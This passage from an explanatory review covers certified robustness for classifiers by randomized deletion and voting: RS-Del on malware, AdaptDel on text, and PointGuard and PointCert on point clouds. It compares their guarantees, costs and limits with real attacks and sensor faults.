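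Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where an attacker edits a program's bytes to avoid detection. On their main dataset, an ordinary network was 98.9% accurate. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted from each copy, accuracy was 96.5%, and the median radius was 137 bytes against any mix of edits. At a radius of 128 bytes, 91% of files were both correctly classified and certified. Deleting 99.9% raised the median radius to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. Accuracy dropped more sharply on a second dataset, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

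Changing how many votes each class needs can also move protection from one class to the other. This raised the median radius for malware to 578 bytes and lowered it for harmless files to 10 bytes. A machine monitor could do the same if missing a fault is worse than a false alarm.

Such heavy deletion works because programs are long. A file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left, whereas a vibration recording of 256 samples would have one or two. With 90% deleted, the recording would keep about 26 samples, and the guarantee could cover at most 6 edits, in any mix. Once the gaps were closed, the remaining samples would also no longer show how fast the machine was vibrating.

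Deleting larger units might avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues ran a version of RS-Del that deletes whole machine instructions instead of bytes. A version for sensor data could delete whole packets, which would leave the waveform within each remaining packet intact. The chest strap that sends heart signals in packets of 73 samples produces about 107 packets a minute. If a network could still classify a one-minute recording with a random half of its packets removed, a unanimous vote across 4,000 such random deletions would certify the classification against the loss of any nine packets.

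### Deleting more from longer inputs

One deletion rate can't suit inputs of very different lengths. *AdaptDel* therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts, so about the same number of words remains. In its main test on film reviews, it deleted 90% of the words in a 230-word review and 97.5% in a 920-word review. By RS-Del's formula, the higher rate raises the largest possible radius against any mix of edits from 6 words to about 27.

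The proof is harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. *AdaptDel* bounds the vote share when the original and the altered text have different deletion rates. A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of lengths.

The table gives accuracy, then the average certified number of word edits. The fixed-rate method is a text version of RS-Del that deletes 90% of the words.

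| Texts | Ordinary network | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel increased the average radius by 14 to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubled it on spam and news but barely changed it on Yelp. *AdaptDel* also reports that a certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts. This number grows exponentially with the radius, so the largest gains correspond to only about five to seven more word edits. Against five existing attacks on text, AdaptDel did about as well as the fixed rate.

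The method would probably add little for sensor models that read fixed-length windows. It might help with recordings that vary in length, such as those of earthquakes or spoken sentences.

### Certificates for point clouds

Point clouds suit this approach because a sample of their points is still a point cloud. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) takes 10,000 random samples of 16 points from each 2,048-point ModelNet40 cloud, classifies each with a PointNet trained on such samples, and returns the most common label.

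If points are deleted, the certificate holds when the winner's lead over the runner-up is greater than Δ. If points are altered, the lead must be greater than 2Δ, because altered points can add votes for the runner-up as well as take votes from the winner. The table shows the leads these formulas require and the certified accuracy, which is the share of test clouds that the method both classifies correctly and certifies.

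| Change | Lead needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points deleted | 33% of votes | 73.4% |
| 30 points altered | 42% | 69.7% |
| 100 points deleted | 55% | 64.3% |
| 150 points deleted | 71% | 53.5% |

Altering 30 points is harder to guard against than deleting 50. PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy under deletion is only three to four percentage points below the accuracy that DUP-Net, the point-adding defence, achieved against an actual attack that deleted the same numbers of points. A stronger attack that deleted as many points could lower DUP-Net's accuracy, but could not push PointGuard's below the guarantee.

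These certificates are also computed from complete clouds. If a system receives a cloud that has already lost 150 of its 2,048 points, even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the system would have given the same answer for the complete cloud.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the element of chance. It applies a hash function, whose outputs are spread almost evenly, to each point's coordinates and uses the result to assign the point to one of 400 groups. Each group casts one vote. Deleting a point affects only its own group, so at most one vote can shift from the winner to the runner-up. Moving a point can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins.

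The number of points that can safely be deleted is the winner's lead divided by two, and the number that can safely be altered is the lead divided by four, both rounded down, with a possible adjustment of one vote for ties. If 331 groups vote for "chair" and 40 for "stool", deleting up to 145 points cannot change the answer, and neither can altering up to 72. PointGuard's estimate of the vote has a small chance of being wrong, but PointCert counts every vote, so its guarantee is certain.

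On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert reached 79% certified accuracy against any mix of 50 added, deleted or altered points. Zhang and colleagues report zero for PointGuard in the same test, but that result depends on their use of 256-point samples, a size chosen so that PointGuard would match PointCert's accuracy without an attack. If 50 points have been altered, about 73% of such samples contain at least one of them, which is too many for any voting margin to guarantee the prediction. PointCert's groups hold only about 25 points each, and PointGuard samples of that size would contain an altered point about 12% of the time.

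Against deletion alone, PointCert can certify the loss of at most 200 points, or 2% of the cloud, even if all 400 groups agree. PointGuard certified the loss of 7% for more than half of its clouds. Zhang and colleagues also found that PointGuard was more accurate under actual attacks that deleted thousands of points. PointCert's groups shrink as points disappear, while PointGuard keeps drawing samples of the same size from the remaining points.

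Both methods depend on a form of deletion training, since a network trained only on complete clouds classifies small samples poorly. For users who can't retrain the classifier, Zhang and colleagues put a second network in front of it to fill in the missing parts of each group's shape. This raised certified accuracy, but less than training the classifier on the groups did.

### Why Gaussian noise certifies so little

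The usual way to certify an ℓ2 bound also takes a vote, but over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added to every value. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winner has a share p, the answer is safe against any change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 99.9% gives about 3.1σ.

Adding noise to copies of the input works for small changes because the noise hides them. A large change remains visible in every noisy copy, but random deletion often removes the changed value, however large the change.

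Liu and colleagues convert the ℓ2 guarantee into one that covers a given number of altered points. They allow for two points being up to 3.46 apart in ModelNet40's coordinates, so covering r altered points requires a safe distance of 3.46√r. With their σ of 0.5, covering even one point requires a safe distance of 6.9 standard deviations, which means the network would have to be wrong on fewer than about two noisy copies in a trillion. The method certified none of the clouds against 30 altered points. It can't certify against deleted points, because its proof requires the number of points to stay the same.

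More noise would extend the guarantee but would also obscure the signal. In the tyre-temperature task, replacing one channel with its mean typically moves the input a distance of 7.1. For a classifier using the same data, a guarantee with a radius of 3σ would cover that distance only if the noise had a standard deviation of about 2.4, more than twice the signal's standard deviation. Randomized ablation over whole channels would count the loss of one channel as a single change.

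### How the guarantees compare with real losses

Most of the faults and attacks in the earlier cases are larger than these certificates cover.

| Loss or attack | Size | Closest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Few-pixel attack, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 1,024 pixels | 7 pixels for half of the images |
| Few-pixel attack, ImageNet | 50 of 50,176 pixels | 16 pixels for half of the images |
| Half of an image's patches missing | 25,088 of 50,176 pixels | 16 pixels for half of the images |
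| Chosen points removed from an object scan | 200 of 1,024 points | 150 of 2,048 for 53.5% of clouds |
| Laser attack on a car's LiDAR | About 3,600 points per scan | None for street scans in these papers |

These guarantees can cover a few dead pixels, but they can barely cover the 200-point attack. With samples of 16 points from a cloud of 1,024, the winning class would need to lead by 97% of the votes. Malware attacks also vary widely in size. Two that edit only file headers typically change fewer than 128 bytes, but others change tens of thousands or even millions.

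No certificate can protect against certain deletions. For example, removing every point on a pedestrian can leave the same scan as an empty road.

It may be possible to certify larger block losses than the table suggests. The certificates assume that an attacker can delete the most damaging elements anywhere in the input, but a broken sensor usually loses neighbouring elements together. Voting on whole patches, packets or channels would count each lost block as one deletion, though this only helps if the network can still recognise the input from the few blocks it keeps.

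### Cost, and data still to be tested

Besides lowering accuracy, voting multiplies the computation. Levine and Feizi run the network 11,000 times to certify one image. RS-Del took 65 hours to certify about 13,900 files with 95% of the bytes deleted, or 17 seconds per file, while the ordinary network classified them all in five minutes. AdaptDel needed two to four seconds per text on a modern graphics processor, slightly less than the fixed-rate method on most datasets because it leaves fewer words in long texts. PointCert took up to half a second for a single object, whereas a system using a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second has only a tenth of a second to process each scan of the whole street.

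Engineers could avoid the time limit by certifying recorded data in advance, and could use the results to compare models before installing one. However, the chosen model would still have to vote on every new input for its guarantee to apply.

None of these five papers tests its certificate on vibration, heart signals, wearable data or combined camera and LiDAR data from cars. PointGuard and PointCert also use scans of real objects, but they classify one object at a time rather than locating objects in a street scene. *AdaptDel* mentions time series as a possible use, but all four of its datasets are text.

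Majority voting doesn't work for virtual sensors because they output numbers, but the median could replace the vote. If a fault affects at most a share Δ of the samples, the new median must lie between the 1/2 − Δ and 1/2 + Δ quantiles of the original estimates. With 11 channels and samples of five, one faulty channel appears in 45% of the samples, so the median stays roughly between the 5th and 95th percentiles. That range could be too wide to be useful. There are only 462 possible samples, so a system could compute them all and avoid relying on random sampling.

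When the system knows which channels are missing, an exhaustive search is simpler. Deleting each channel and each pair of channels in turn takes 66 extra runs. For that recording, the largest change in the output across those runs is an exact bound on the effect of losing one or two channels.
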